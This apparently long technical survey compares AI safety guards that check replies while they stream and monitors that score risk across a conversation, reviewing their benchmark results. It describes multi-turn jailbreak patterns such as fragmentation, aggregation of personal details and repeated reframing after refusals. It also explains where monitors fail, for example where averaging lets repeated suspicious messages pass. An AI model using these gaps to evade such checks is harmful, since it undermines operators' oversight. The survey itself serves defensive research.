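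In June, Anthropic released a model behind an overly broad filter rather than wait for a better one. It is waiting with its newest models, which suggests that it doesn't think a wide safety margin and a fallback model would be enough. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on the essay, objects that Anthropic alone decides when its pauses end. The company could partly answer this by publishing the attack success rate and false-positive rate that its filters must meet before the next release.

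## Qwen3Guard and other guards that judge a reply while it is written

Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba's Qwen team described in October 2025, comes in one version for finished text and another for replies in progress. Outsiders can download it and measure how quickly it flags a reply, unlike Anthropic's exchange classifier, which checks a reply while Claude writes it.

A guard that needs the full reply either makes the user wait or classifies the text after the user has seen it. A streaming guard avoids both problems, but it has to judge unfinished text. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a reply that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could turn into a refusal, a textbook overview or a usable procedure. Streaming therefore adds two kinds of mistake: premature stops, which cut off replies that would have stayed harmless, and late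 stops, which come after the user has seen something harmful.

### One harmless reply, checked at different times

Suppose a user asks whether bleach and ammonia work well together for cleaning a bathroom, and the chat model writes this invented reply:

> Mixing bleach with ammonia makes toxic gas and is never safe. The surface needs a good rinse before you switch from one to the other. If you smell fumes, the safe response is to open a window and leave the room.

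The reply has 34 words, in sentences of 11, 12 and 11. If each word is one token, a token-level guard that stops a reply after flagging two tokens in a row would flag "toxic" and then "gas". The reply would stop at the seventh word, and the user would never get the safety advice. A guard that waits for the end of the sentence would read "is never safe" before it decides.

| When the guard checks | Guard calls | Words the user sees | Words seen if the last sentence were harmful |
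|---|---|---|---|
| After each word, before showing it | 7 | 6 | 23 or slightly more |
| After each sentence, before showing it | 3 | 34 | 23 |
| After the whole reply, before showing it | 1 | 34 | 0 |
| After the whole reply, which the user has already seen | 1 | 34 | 34 |

The last column assumes that every guard passes the first two sentences and catches the third. The number of calls is only a rough measure of compute, because a token-level guard can process just one new token per call.

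### Qwen3Guard's two versions

Both versions of Qwen3Guard come in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and support up to 119 languages and dialects. The generative version works much like Llama Guard and also judges only the latest message. When that message is a reply, it records whether the chat model refused.

Qwen3Guard differs from Llama Guard mainly in that it adds a third label to "safe" and "unsafe": "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whose policy applies. An operator can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

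Few of the training examples were labelled controversial at first, so the Qwen team relabelled the data to get more. They split it in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the examples on which the two models disagreed became controversial. The label therefore marks examples whose verdict depends on the mix of training data, which is a plausible but inexact substitute for asking people where they disagree.

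Qwen3Guard's F1 score depends heavily on the choice of mode. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the 4-billion-parameter generative version scores 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode on the prompts of Aegis, a safety benchmark. On OpenAI's moderation set, loose mode scores higher, at 80.7 compared with 68.3 in strict mode, because the two test sets have different standards for what counts as unsafe.

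The streaming version adds two small classifiers, called heads, to the last layer of a Qwen3 language model instead of writing out its verdict. One head classifies the user's prompt at its final token, and the other classifies each token of the reply as it arrives. Both assign one of the same three labels and predict the type of harm. To avoid stopping a reply over a single odd word, the system flags it only when two tokens in a row are labeled unsafe or controversial.

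### Finding the point where harm begins

To train the reply head, the Qwen team needed to know where in each reply the harm started, but most datasets label only the reply as a whole. They estimated the starting point in three steps:

1. They cut the reply after each token and had several language models continue it.
2. The generative Qwen3Guard judged the completed replies. A token became a candidate if at least 85% of the replies that continued from it were unsafe or controversial.
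3. A larger language model read only the text up to the candidate token and judged whether it was already unsafe, without guessing what came next.

The first token to pass both tests marks the start of the harm. Earlier tokens count as safe, and that token and all later ones get the label of the whole reply. The third step is needed because a harmful request can lead to harmful continuations almost regardless of how the reply starts. Without this step, a neutral opening such as "The first thing" might count as unsafe.

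Anthropic's 2025 token-level classifier was trained with the whole reply's label at every token. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from whole-reply labels but gradually refines the token-level targets during training.

### How much the streaming version loses

The table compares the average F1 of the two versions. Each average uses the better of the two modes on each benchmark, so both averages are somewhat higher than they would be in practice.

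| Size | English prompts, generative | English prompts, streaming | English replies, generative | English replies, streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 88.1 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| 4B | 89.3 | 89.1 | 83.7 | 81.8 |
| 8B | 90.0 | 88.3 | 83.9 | 81.1 |

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard scores two to three points lower on replies than the version that reads the whole reply. The Qwen team attributes the gap to the streaming version's simpler classification head and to the text it hasn't yet seen when it judges. Both versions read the whole prompt before judging it, so missing text can't explain the gap on prompts. The gap on replies is one to two points larger, so the missing text accounts for roughly that much.

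The simpler head can lower F1 much more in other languages. On a set of prompts in about 40 languages, the smallest model's F1 falls from 74.8 in the generative version to 64.4 in the streaming version. The two larger models lose only one to three points.

An operator could instead run the generative version repeatedly on the unfinished reply, but that takes much more computation. If it starts again from the beginning every 32 tokens, a 640-token reply takes 20 runs and 6,720 tokens of reading (32 + 64 + … + 640). The streaming version reads each of the 640 tokens once.

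The Qwen team measured detection delay by having people mark the first unsafe or controversial sentence in 813 replies. The streaming guard's first flag fell inside the marked sentence about 86% of the time. It did worse on 569 replies that included the chat model's reasoning, which tends to be long and informal, and detected the harm within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of them.

Those figures would be more useful with a false-positive rate. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) set the smallest streaming model's threshold on 1,703 safe replies, then retested the model on the same 813 replies.

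| Limit on safe replies flagged | Unsafe replies detected | Median delay after harm begins |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84.7% | 7 tokens |
| 1% | 61.0% | 17 tokens |

With the stricter limit, the guard misses far more unsafe replies and takes longer to flag the ones it catches. The safe replies came from safety datasets, so false alarms may be rarer in everyday chat.

Zibakhsh and colleagues also found that this guard increased the time per token by 84–89% when run beside a chat model of the same size, on one GPU with one user. The relative slowdown would be much smaller with a large chat model. Their own design reuses the chat model's weights and stored calculations. At the 5% limit, it detected 83.6% of the unsafe replies and added about 3.5% to the time per token.

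When the guard flags something, a system can also have the chat model try again instead of ending the reply. In one of the Qwen team's experiments, the system held back 40 tokens at a time and, after each flag from the streaming guard, went back and had the model retry, up to five times. The share of replies that another model judged safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and users would have waited for about 70 extra tokens on average.

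### StreamGuard: forecasting the rest of the reply

Qwen3Guard's labels depend on finding the exact token where a reply becomes harmful. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a guard, StreamGuard, to predict how harmful the finished reply is likely to be.

They also sample continuations, but they keep the average score instead of turning it into a yes or no:

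*v*ₜ = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₆) / 16

Here *v*ₜ is the training target at token *t*, and each *s* is a score between 0 and 1 for one completed reply. Four language models write four continuations each, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scores them in strict mode. If 12 of the 16 completed replies score 1 and the rest score 0, the target is 0.75. Qwen3Guard's own method would label that token safe, because 75% is below its 85% cut-off. At the last token, StreamGuard's target is the true label of the finished reply.

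StreamGuard forecasts harm, so it can stop a reply before anything harmful has appeared. This is useful if the forecast is right, but the stop is premature if the chat model was about to refuse.

Kavumba and colleagues tested guards on the Qwen team's 813 unsafe replies. They counted a stop as on time if it came before the end of the marked sentence and late if it came afterwards. If the guard never stopped the reply, they counted a miss. The Qwen3Guard rows are for the streaming version in strict mode.

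| Guard | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 88.3% | 2.1% | 9.6% |
| StreamGuard 1B | 92.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% |
| StreamGuard 3B | 92.4% | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| StreamGuard 8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |

StreamGuard is slightly ahead of Qwen3Guard at every size. The largest StreamGuard model stops about 22 more replies on time, out of 813, than the largest Qwen3Guard model. Neither guard had consistently fewer false alarms on a separate set of harmless replies that share vocabulary with harmful ones. StreamGuard flagged 4.5% of them at the largest size, against 4.6% for Qwen3Guard, but 6.0% against 4.9% at the middle size.

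The results also depend on how the researchers built the forecast. When they trained on the worst of the 16 scores instead of the average, on-time stops rose to 95.1% and false alarms to 6.8%. When only a Qwen model wrote the continuations, on-time stops fell to 85.9%, compared with 93.8% when only a Llama model did.

A bigger problem is that the timing test can't detect premature stops. Every reply in the test is unsafe, and the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of them. A guard that ignored the reply and flagged it at the first word because the request looked dangerous would be counted as on time in every case.

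Lenin and colleagues found that a guard can learn almost exactly this shortcut. They tested an early version of their own streaming guard on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. It judged both replies correctly in only 13.9% of the pairs, while random guessing would get 25%. The likely cause was that only 2.2% of the unsafe replies in its training data had any harmless text before the harm began.

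They then trained the guard further on 106,043 new replies. About half of the unsafe ones turned harmful partway through. After they averaged the old and new weights, F1 on six English benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, which is 2.6 points above the best streaming Qwen3Guard, and false positives fell by 38%. If StreamGuard judged replies by their prompts, a timing test made mostly of replies that are harmful from the first sentence wouldn't reveal it, though none of these results shows that it does.

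### SentGuard: waiting for a natural break

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SentGuard* that single tokens carry too little meaning for a stable verdict. Their guard checks the reply at the end of each sentence and also at commas, so the pieces are only about 10 tokens long. An average reply in their latency test had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, which means 16 guard calls. A token-level guard would need 160 calls, and a guard that waits for the end would need one.

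The system hides each piece of the reply until SentGuard passes it, and the chat model writes the next piece in the meantime. A check takes about 36 milliseconds. At 160 tokens per second, the chat model needs 62.5 milliseconds to write 10 tokens, so the check finishes first and only the last check adds a delay. If the chat model paused for every check, the 16 checks would add 576 milliseconds.

Some rules don't require a learned guard. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes a text-matching system that gives exactly the same result on a stream as on buffered text. It works only for narrow rules that the operator can spell out, and it can't recognise a paraphrase.

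To train SentGuard, the researchers built StreamSafe, a collection of about 62,000 full and partial conversations, each labeled safe, uncertain or unsafe. For each unsafe reply, they found the first harmful sentence and cut the reply at several points. They labeled each shortened version safe if it ended before that sentence and unsafe if it included it. Training on these partial replies raised the share of unsafe replies that SentGuard caught within two pieces from 61% to 89% on WildGuardTest, a public benchmark.

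The main test covered four public benchmarks and a held-out part of StreamSafe. The table averages the results over all five.

| Measure | SentGuard | Qwen3Guard streaming, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies flagged within two pieces | 90.5% | 69.6% |
| Unsafe replies flagged within six pieces | 97.4% | 88.0% |
| Safe replies flagged at any point | 7.4% | 9.3% |

Part of this lead comes from StreamSafe, where SentGuard had an advantage because it was trained on similar data. Without StreamSafe, the gap at two pieces shrinks from 21 points to 13, which is still substantial.

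Yu and colleagues count from the start of the reply, not from the start of the harm, so these figures don't show how many stops were on time, late or missed. If the harm begins in the fifth piece and the guard flags the reply at the second, that counts as an early success, even though nothing harmful had been written yet. The 2.6% of unsafe replies that SentGuard hadn't flagged after six pieces could be late stops, misses or replies whose harm came later.

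A guard that judges unfinished replies needs training on partial text. False alarms are a second reason not to use a finished-text guard for this job. In the same test, the generative 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 45% of the safe replies in StreamSafe at some point, compared with 13% for the streaming version.

### FreoStream: a second opinion before stopping

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a second check to the early flags of a token-level guard, the smallest streaming Qwen3Guard. When the guard flags a token, a second version of the same model, with a small set of added weights, predicts roughly how the reply will continue, then reasons about the text and gives its own verdict. The system stops the reply only if both verdicts are "unsafe". In the bleach example, the second check might predict a safety warning and let the reply continue.

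To make training data for the second check, the researchers had GPT-4o read replies cut at random points, summarize the likely continuation, and reason about its safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared each summary with the real continuation. The researchers discarded examples whose summary was a poor match or whose reasoning contradicted the known label. The token-level labels for the first check came from the largest streaming Qwen3Guard.

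Wang and colleagues measured wrongly refused requests and successful attacks, not when the guard stopped a reply. The table gives averages over four sets of harmless but sensitive requests and four types of jailbreak. GPT-4o was the chat model, and GPT-5 was the grader.

| Guard | Harmless requests refused | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard streaming, 0.6B | 28.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3Guard streaming, 8B | 11.4% | 24.0% |
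| FreoStream | 7.2% | 12.5% |
| FreoStream without the second check | 28.7% | 12.0% |

The second check accounts for nearly all of the drop in refusals, and it raises the share of attacks that get through by only half a percentage point. It can only cancel a stop, so it cannot catch harmful replies that the first check misses.

The improvement against attacks comes from further training of the first check. The researchers wanted it to benefit from the reasoning data without learning irrelevant skills such as predicting text. They therefore combined two gradients, which are the directions in which training would adjust the weights:

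*g* = *g*ₛ + *c* · *g*ₛ = (1 + *c*) · *g*ₛ

The gradient from the token-level labels is *g*ₛ, and *c* measures how closely the gradient from the reasoning data aligns with it. The result is always a multiple of *g*ₛ, so the reasoning data can make a training step larger or smaller, or reverse it if the two gradients conflict strongly, but can't otherwise change its direction. Ordinary training on the same token-level labels might therefore give much of the same benefit. The version without this method scored almost the same as the original Qwen3Guard, so that comparison doesn't show whether it would.

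The second check also takes time, since it can generate up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning while the chat model keeps writing. Unless the system holds back the new text, the user may see more of a harmful reply than with Qwen3Guard alone. The total running time was close to that of the original guard, but it doesn't measure how much text a user would see before the reply is stopped.

### Fast verdicts and long conversations

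StreamGuard, SentGuard and FreoStream all judge a reply alongside the user's request, so they are exchange classifiers that run before the reply is complete. Streaming itself does not limit how much text a guard can take as input, so a developer could also give an open streaming guard a long conversation history. Without that history, even a guard that stops harmful replies within a few tokens can miss a fragmentation attack.

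## Scores that accumulate over a conversation

A message-level guard keeps no record of its earlier verdicts, so ten slightly suspicious messages in a row can all pass. Several research groups have tried to address this with a score that accumulates over the conversation. Some add up points for suspicious phrases, while others train a small network to carry a summary of the conversation from one message to the next.

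### Harmless messages, harmful session

Accumulating scores are meant to detect what Mishra and colleagues call conversational risk accumulation (CRA), a harmful session in which no single turn reaches the message threshold, but a score *G* that also uses the history reaches the conversation threshold. If both thresholds are 0.7, a harmful session with turn scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 qualifies if *G* reaches 0.7 at any point.

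Whether a session qualifies depends on the message-level guard, because a strong guard may flag a turn that a weak one passes, and then the session no longer counts. The condition on *G* is easy to meet, since someone can always write a function that fires on one known session. The practical test is whether a function built from other conversations fires on this one without also firing on harmless ones.

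Fragmentation is one of five listed patterns. In aggregation leakage, the user collects harmless-looking facts about a person until there are enough to identify or target them. In behavioural conditioning, the user keeps reframing a refused request until the model gives way. The other two patterns are a slow change of goal and the planting of false instructions early in a chat.

### Why an average fails

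*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) describes a formula for a proxy, a program that sits between an application and a chat model. The proxy has to decide almost instantly whether to block a conversation, without calling another language model. It compares each user message with a list of text patterns. For example, an attempt to give the model a new, unrestricted role scores 0.5, and a claim that an administrator has approved an exception scores 0.3. The proxy blocks a conversation when its score reaches 0.7.

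An obvious way to score the conversation is to average the messages, perhaps giving later ones more weight. But if every message scores *s*, any weighted average is also *s*:

Σ *s* · *w*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ = *s*

If each message scores 0.5, the average stays at 0.5 however many messages the user sends, so the proxy would never block them.

Corll's alternative starts from the worst message and adds to it:

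score = *peak* + 0.45 · *share* + 0.15 · (*categories* − 1) + bonuses

Here *peak* is the highest score of any message, *share* is the fraction of messages that match a pattern, and *categories* is the number of different categories those messages match. The total increases by 0.2 when scores rise over at least three messages in a row, and by 0.7 when the user keeps resending nearly the same text. It cannot exceed 1.

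The table compares the two methods on invented dialogues. Each suspicious message scores 0.5 and matches the same category, and no bonus applies. The average gives the last message twice the weight of the first, as in Corll's example.

| Dialogue | Weighted average | Peak + accumulation | Blocked by the new formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 messages, all suspicious | 0.50 | 0.95 | Yes |
| 2 messages, both suspicious | 0.50 | 0.95 | Yes |
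| 20 messages, only the last suspicious | 0.03 | 0.52 | No |
| 20 messages, the first 8 suspicious | 0.16 | 0.68 | No |
| 2 messages, only the last suspicious | 0.33 | 0.73 | Yes |

The new formula blocks the twenty-message attack that the average lets through. However, it gives the same score, 0.95, to a conversation with two suspicious messages out of two, because it depends on the share of suspicious messages, not their number. It blocks a user who sends one suspicious message out of two but passes one who sends eight out of twenty. Despite its name, the formula accumulates very little, and adding harmless messages lowers the score.

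A true running sum does count. *SafeDream* (2026) uses CUSUM, a standard method for spotting a change in a noisy series:

*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + *Λ*ₜ − *κ*)

*Λ*ₜ is the risk score of turn *t*, converted to a logit, and *κ* is the average logit in harmless conversations. If the logit of each suspicious turn exceeds *κ* by 0.5 and the alarm level is 4, the total triggers the alarm at the eighth suspicious turn. A turn in between with a logit of exactly *κ* doesn't change the total.

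### How Corll built the attacks

Corll's formula caught 90.8% of the 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.20% of the 10,066 harmless conversations. This false-positive rate is fairly believable for ordinary chat, since 10,000 of the harmless conversations are real ones from WildChat.

The recall is much less informative. Corll wrote nine of the attacks by hand and assembled the other 579 from sentences in WildJailbreak, a public collection of adversarial prompts. These sentences came from four of the formula's own categories, and Corll arranged them in patterns that earn points under the formula, such as one category throughout, a mix of categories, or a gradual escalation. High recall on these dialogues therefore mostly confirms that the formula works as intended.

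The tuning results show how uniform the attacks are. When Corll raised the weight on *share* from 0.375 to 0.4, recall jumped from 77.4% to 89.8%. About 73 more attacks reached the threshold of 0.7 because their messages all scored 0.3, and the new weight added exactly 0.4. Real attacks would be unlikely to have such similar scores. Corll reports tuning and testing on separate data, but both sets of results have the same counts, recall and false-positive rate at the chosen setting, so the test may have reused the tuning data.

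The formula caught nothing in two other collections, whose attacks use ordinary language. If no message matches a pattern, every message scores 0 and there is nothing to add up. Corll reasonably treats these attacks as out of scope for text patterns, but they are also the attacks a message-level guard is most likely to miss.

Combining the scores differently doesn't solve this problem. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a running-sum monitor on 6,000 conversations. The monitor flagged 12.1% of the successful jailbreaks and 15.1% of the other conversations, which is worse than flagging at random.

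### DeepContext: a learned summary

Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, let a network learn what to carry forward. A fine-tuned version of BERT, a small language model, turns each user message into a list of 1,024 numbers. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is a network designed for sequences, then uses this list to update a hidden state that it keeps between messages:

*h*ₜ = (1 − *z*ₜ) · *h*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ · *h̃*ₜ

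The old state is *h*ₜ₋₁, and *h̃*ₜ is a proposed new state that the network computes from the current message and the old state. The gate *z*ₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the state moves towards the proposal. If one number in the state is 0.2, its proposed value is 0.8 and its gate is 0.25, the new value is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. The full state has 2,048 numbers, each with its own gate.

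The final classifier receives both the GRU's state and the current message. With the state alone, it might miss a blatantly harmful request after a long harmless conversation, because the earlier messages could outweigh the request in the state.

Albrethsen and colleagues trained the system on about 437,000 conversations and tested it on 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless chats. The false-positive rates in the table are calculated from the published recall and precision, so they are approximate.

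| Guard | F1 | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 3.5% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 5.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 3.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 5.9% |

DeepContext caught far more attacks than Granite Guardian at nearly the same false-positive rate, so a looser threshold can't explain that gap, though it could explain part of the gap between DeepContext and Qwen3Guard. DeepContext also took only 19 milliseconds per message, because it processes just the new message and not the whole transcript.

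Albrethsen and colleagues also tested four guards without a hidden state, and none did better with more history. Llama Guard 4's F1 was 0.51 with the last five turns and 0.42 with the whole conversation, and Qwen3Guard's was 0.51 either way. They think a long harmless opening dilutes the evidence of an attack. Llama Guard's result is probably also due to its standard instruction, which limits the verdict to the last message.

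DeepContext calls for caution, partly because most of its authors work at Highflame, also known as Javelin, which provides security guardrails for companies, according to Portkey's *Javelin (Highflame)*. Some of the test data also came from the same collections as the training data, although the conversations differed. In addition, DeepContext encodes only the user's messages. In Salmani and Lewis's experiment, the user's messages grew milder while the chat model's replies kept getting worse, so a monitor like DeepContext would have to rely on what its hidden state had retained from earlier messages.

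A network can also combine messages without a running state. The detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, from the security company Zscaler, summarises each turn separately, then compares all the summaries at once. It can also look back at individual words in any turn. On 14,038 conversations, it caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and flagged 2.8% of the safe conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3% and flagged 5.8%, but it wasn't specially trained for the task, whereas the detector had trained on many of the same attack strategies.

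The more useful comparison is with a version of the detector that averages the summaries, which had a recall of only 75.6% and flagged 4.6% of the safe conversations. Corll's objection to averages therefore seems to apply to learned summaries as well as to scores, because a few telling turns get lost among many ordinary ones.

### CRA-Net: drift, disclosure and compliance

Mishra and colleagues chose three measurements in advance, each aimed at a different way for risk to build up:

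- **Drift** is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the user's stated aim at the start and a summary of the conversation now. It is 0 if the two point in the same direction and grows as the subject changes.
- **Disclosure** tracks what the model has revealed about each person, organisation or place. It gives more weight to sensitive details and rises faster as a profile nears completion.
- **Compliance** measures whether refusals are becoming rarer. It is the negative of the slope of a straight line fitted to recent refusals.

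For one person with six equally sensitive details, the disclosure score is the cube of the share revealed. Revealing three details gives 0.5³ = 0.125, five gives 0.58, and all six gives 1. For the compliance signal, suppose the model refuses three times and then answers three times. With refusals scored as 1 and answers as 0, a line fitted to the sequence has a slope of about −0.26. Reversing the sign gives a signal of +0.26.

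The simplest monitor rescales the three signals and adds them with fixed weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. CRA-Net replaces this sum with a small GRU of about 52,000 parameters. The GRU also takes other measurements as input, including the length of each reply and the score from any message-level guard already in use.

To test both, the researchers generated CRA-Bench, a set of 1,200 conversations with eight user messages each. Half are attacks and half are harmless "twins" on the same topics. The attacks cover fragmentation, conditioning and aggregation leakage. The researchers built the first version from fixed templates. For the second, GPT-4o-mini wrote eight paraphrases of every template sentence. The table gives AUROC, and the last two columns use the paraphrased version.

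| Detector | Original wording | Paraphrased | Fragmentation | Aggregation leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-weight sum | 0.598 | 0.569 | 0.971 | 0.336 |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 | 0.417 | 0.867 |
| CRA-Net, family-adversarial | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.735 | 0.979 |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the transcript | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

CRA-Net's drop from 0.993 to 0.829 suggests that it had partly memorised the template sentences. The family-adversarial version has an extra training goal that discourages the network from encoding which type of attack it is reading. This version scored lower on the original wording, but its score did not drop when the wording changed.

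The fixed-weight sum did very well on fragmentation but worse than chance on aggregation leakage. The harmless conversations paired with the aggregation leakage attacks were about historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, and they mentioned more names and places than the attacks, which targeted invented people. The disclosure signal therefore rated a chat about Marie Curie as riskier than an attempt to profile someone. It would have the same problem with conversations on an ordinary history chatbot.

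CRA-Net also generalised poorly to new types of attack. When Mishra and colleagues left fragmentation out of the training data, the network's AUROC on paraphrased fragmentation attacks was 0.16. Training on four other types instead of two raised it only to 0.34. Both figures are below 0.5, so the network usually gave fragmentation attacks lower scores than harmless conversations. The researchers don't recommend CRA-Net as a general guard against unfamiliar attacks.

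The results look much better at the researchers' preferred threshold of 0.492. On a larger version of CRA-Bench with five types of attack, the family-adversarial network caught every attack in the test set and flagged none of 1,000 ordinary chats. But at a threshold of 0.476, it flagged all 1,000. A monitor this sensitive to its threshold would be very hard to run safely. The paper also reports 90% recall at the lower threshold, although lowering a threshold cannot reduce recall. The 90% is probably the recall the researchers targeted on separate validation data.

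### When the detector only counts messages

CRA-Bench keeps every conversation to eight user messages because an earlier test, on the CoSafe data, was misleading. The fixed-weight sum reached an AUROC of 0.9999 in that test, but message counts alone perfectly separate the CoSafe attacks from the comparison group.

Mishra and colleagues then compared the 750 CoSafe attacks, which had three user messages each, with 132 ordinary chats of the same length from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations. The AUROC of the fixed-weight sum fell to 0.083. Drift was higher in the harmless chats because ordinary users change the subject, while an attacker working towards one goal often stays close to it. With the threshold they had set on CoSafe, the monitor flagged 120 out of 120 harmless conversations.

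In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) found a similar problem on a different task. They had Llama 3.1 8B attack four models, including a copy of itself, in 7,525 conversations and tried to predict which attacks would succeed. They represented each conversation as a path through a space of meanings and measured features such as the path's length and directness. Their classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991.

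Nearly all of the classifier's performance came from conversation length. Successful attacks stopped as soon as they worked, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones ran to the eight-turn limit. Removing the number of turns from the classifier's input made no difference, because the length of the path carried the same information. When the researchers used only conversations with at least six turns and cut them all to the first six, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. The shape of a conversation still carries some signal, but it is far too weak to justify blocking users.

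Conversation length may also explain some of DeepContext's results. Its test attacks have a median of seven turns and its harmless chats a median of four. A GRU can easily learn to count turns, and Albrethsen and colleagues don't report how well a turn count alone would do. Longer conversations also give any guard that runs at every turn more chances to fire. Length probably doesn't explain all of DeepContext's lead over the other guards, because they all scored the same conversations. But only DeepContext had trained on data in which attacks might also have been longer.

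### A general guard with the transcript

The strongest evidence against building a special accumulator comes from Mishra and colleagues' own paper. They trained CRA-Net only on CRA-Bench, then tested it on the 750 CoSafe attacks and 222 harmless ShareGPT chats, each with three user messages. They also tested two small general-purpose guards, not trained on CRA-Bench, on the full transcripts.

| Detector | AUROC |
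|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B), reading the transcript | 0.997 |
| CRA-Net, family-adversarial | 0.929 |
| CRA-Net | 0.919 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B), reading the transcript | 0.695 |
| Fixed-weight sum | 0.063 |

Qwen3Guard performed best by a wide margin, without a hidden state or any measure of drift. It led Llama Guard 3 by much more than it led CRA-Net, so the choice of guard mattered more here than whether the detector had a special way of tracking the conversation. CRA-Net's threshold, which the researchers had chosen on CRA-Bench, also worked poorly, and at that setting it caught only 20.7% of these attacks.

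For *CoSafe*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 expand single harmful prompts into three-turn dialogues, and improved the results by hand only where GPT-4's safety mechanisms interfered. Mishra and colleagues are therefore mostly wrong to describe the attacks as human-authored. In each dialogue, the harmful question comes last and refers back to something earlier. One example asks for insults aimed at "a person with this condition" after earlier messages have identified the condition as schizophrenia.

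A guard needs the history to interpret that question, but it doesn't need to accumulate a score over the conversation. Once the meaning of "this condition" is clear, the last message is harmful by itself. Qwen3Guard's design suits this case because it judges the latest message in context. The researchers had also removed harmless chats that contained unsafe keywords, which made the remaining ones easy to tell apart from the attacks.

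The AUROC and false-positive rate reported for Qwen3Guard also conflict. The paper gives a false-positive rate of 100% at 90% recall, which means that catching 90% of the attacks would require flagging every harmless chat. In that case, the AUROC could be at most 0.95. Either one of the figures is wrong, or the researchers computed the false-positive rate in an unusual way.

Qwen3Guard looked much worse in DeepContext's test, where the 8-billion-parameter version caught only 36% of the attacks. The two results can both be right, because a guard that ranks conversations well can still miss most attacks if its threshold is too high. DeepContext's attacks were also different, and included attempts by human testers at a hacking conference, which are probably harder to recognise than a harmful question with a pronoun in it.

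Mishra and colleagues designed CRA-Bench so that detecting an attack would require the conversation history. With five types of attack, both general guards scored almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.992 for Qwen3Guard and 0.996 for Llama Guard 3. But the researchers don't report running either guard on one message at a time, so they haven't shown that the individual messages look harmless, as their definition requires. In the fragmentation template, the last message asks the model to put the pieces together, and that request alone may reveal the attack.

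Running Qwen3Guard on each message alone, and then again with the history, would largely show whether these attacks call for a special accumulator. If it did equally well both ways, the attacks would not be examples of accumulated risk. If it did well only with the history, a general guard that rereads the transcript would be enough for attacks like these, though it would use more compute per turn. An accumulator would then be worth adding mainly where rereading is too slow or where the pieces never come together in a single message.

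## Models that reason about the whole dialogue before answering

A guard that rereads the transcript usually uses its verdict only to block. Two newer designs instead use their reading of the dialogue to change the reply. In STREAM, a separate model adds a warning to the user's message and leaves the decision to the chat model. In TRACE, the chat model itself writes an assessment of the conversation before each answer. Both reason in words, unlike the learned conversation scores, which reduce the dialogue to numbers.

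### STREAM: a warning added to the prompt

*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter moderator that runs between the user and the chat model. The moderator reads the dialogue so far, reasons for up to 400 tokens and decides whether to raise an alert. If it does, the system appends to the user's message a short warning about the possible harm, and the chat model can still answer.

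A false alarm should therefore do less harm than it would with a guard that blocks, and the moderator is instructed to raise an alert when in doubt. Anthropic uses a similar method in its own products, described as "response steering" in *Building safeguards for Claude*. A classifier that detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware can trigger extra instructions in Claude's system prompt.

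Kuo and colleagues trained the moderator on 2,177 dialogues from known multi-turn attacks on GPT-4 models. People labelled every turn with one of 37 types of harm and a severity from 0 to 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote reasoning to fit those labels, and the moderator learned to produce both the reasoning and the warning. The labellers knew the attacker's goal from the start. This helps them spot the early steps of an attack, but it may also teach the moderator to see bad intent in messages that look innocent without that knowledge.

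The table gives the average success rate of three multi-turn attacks. Each moderator received the dialogue and could at most add a warning.

| Moderator | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 84.7% | 80.7% |
| STREAM's model before training | 79.3% | 78.7% | 74.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 77.3% | 78.0% | 75.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 66.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
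| STREAM | 40.7% | 58.0% | 57.3% |

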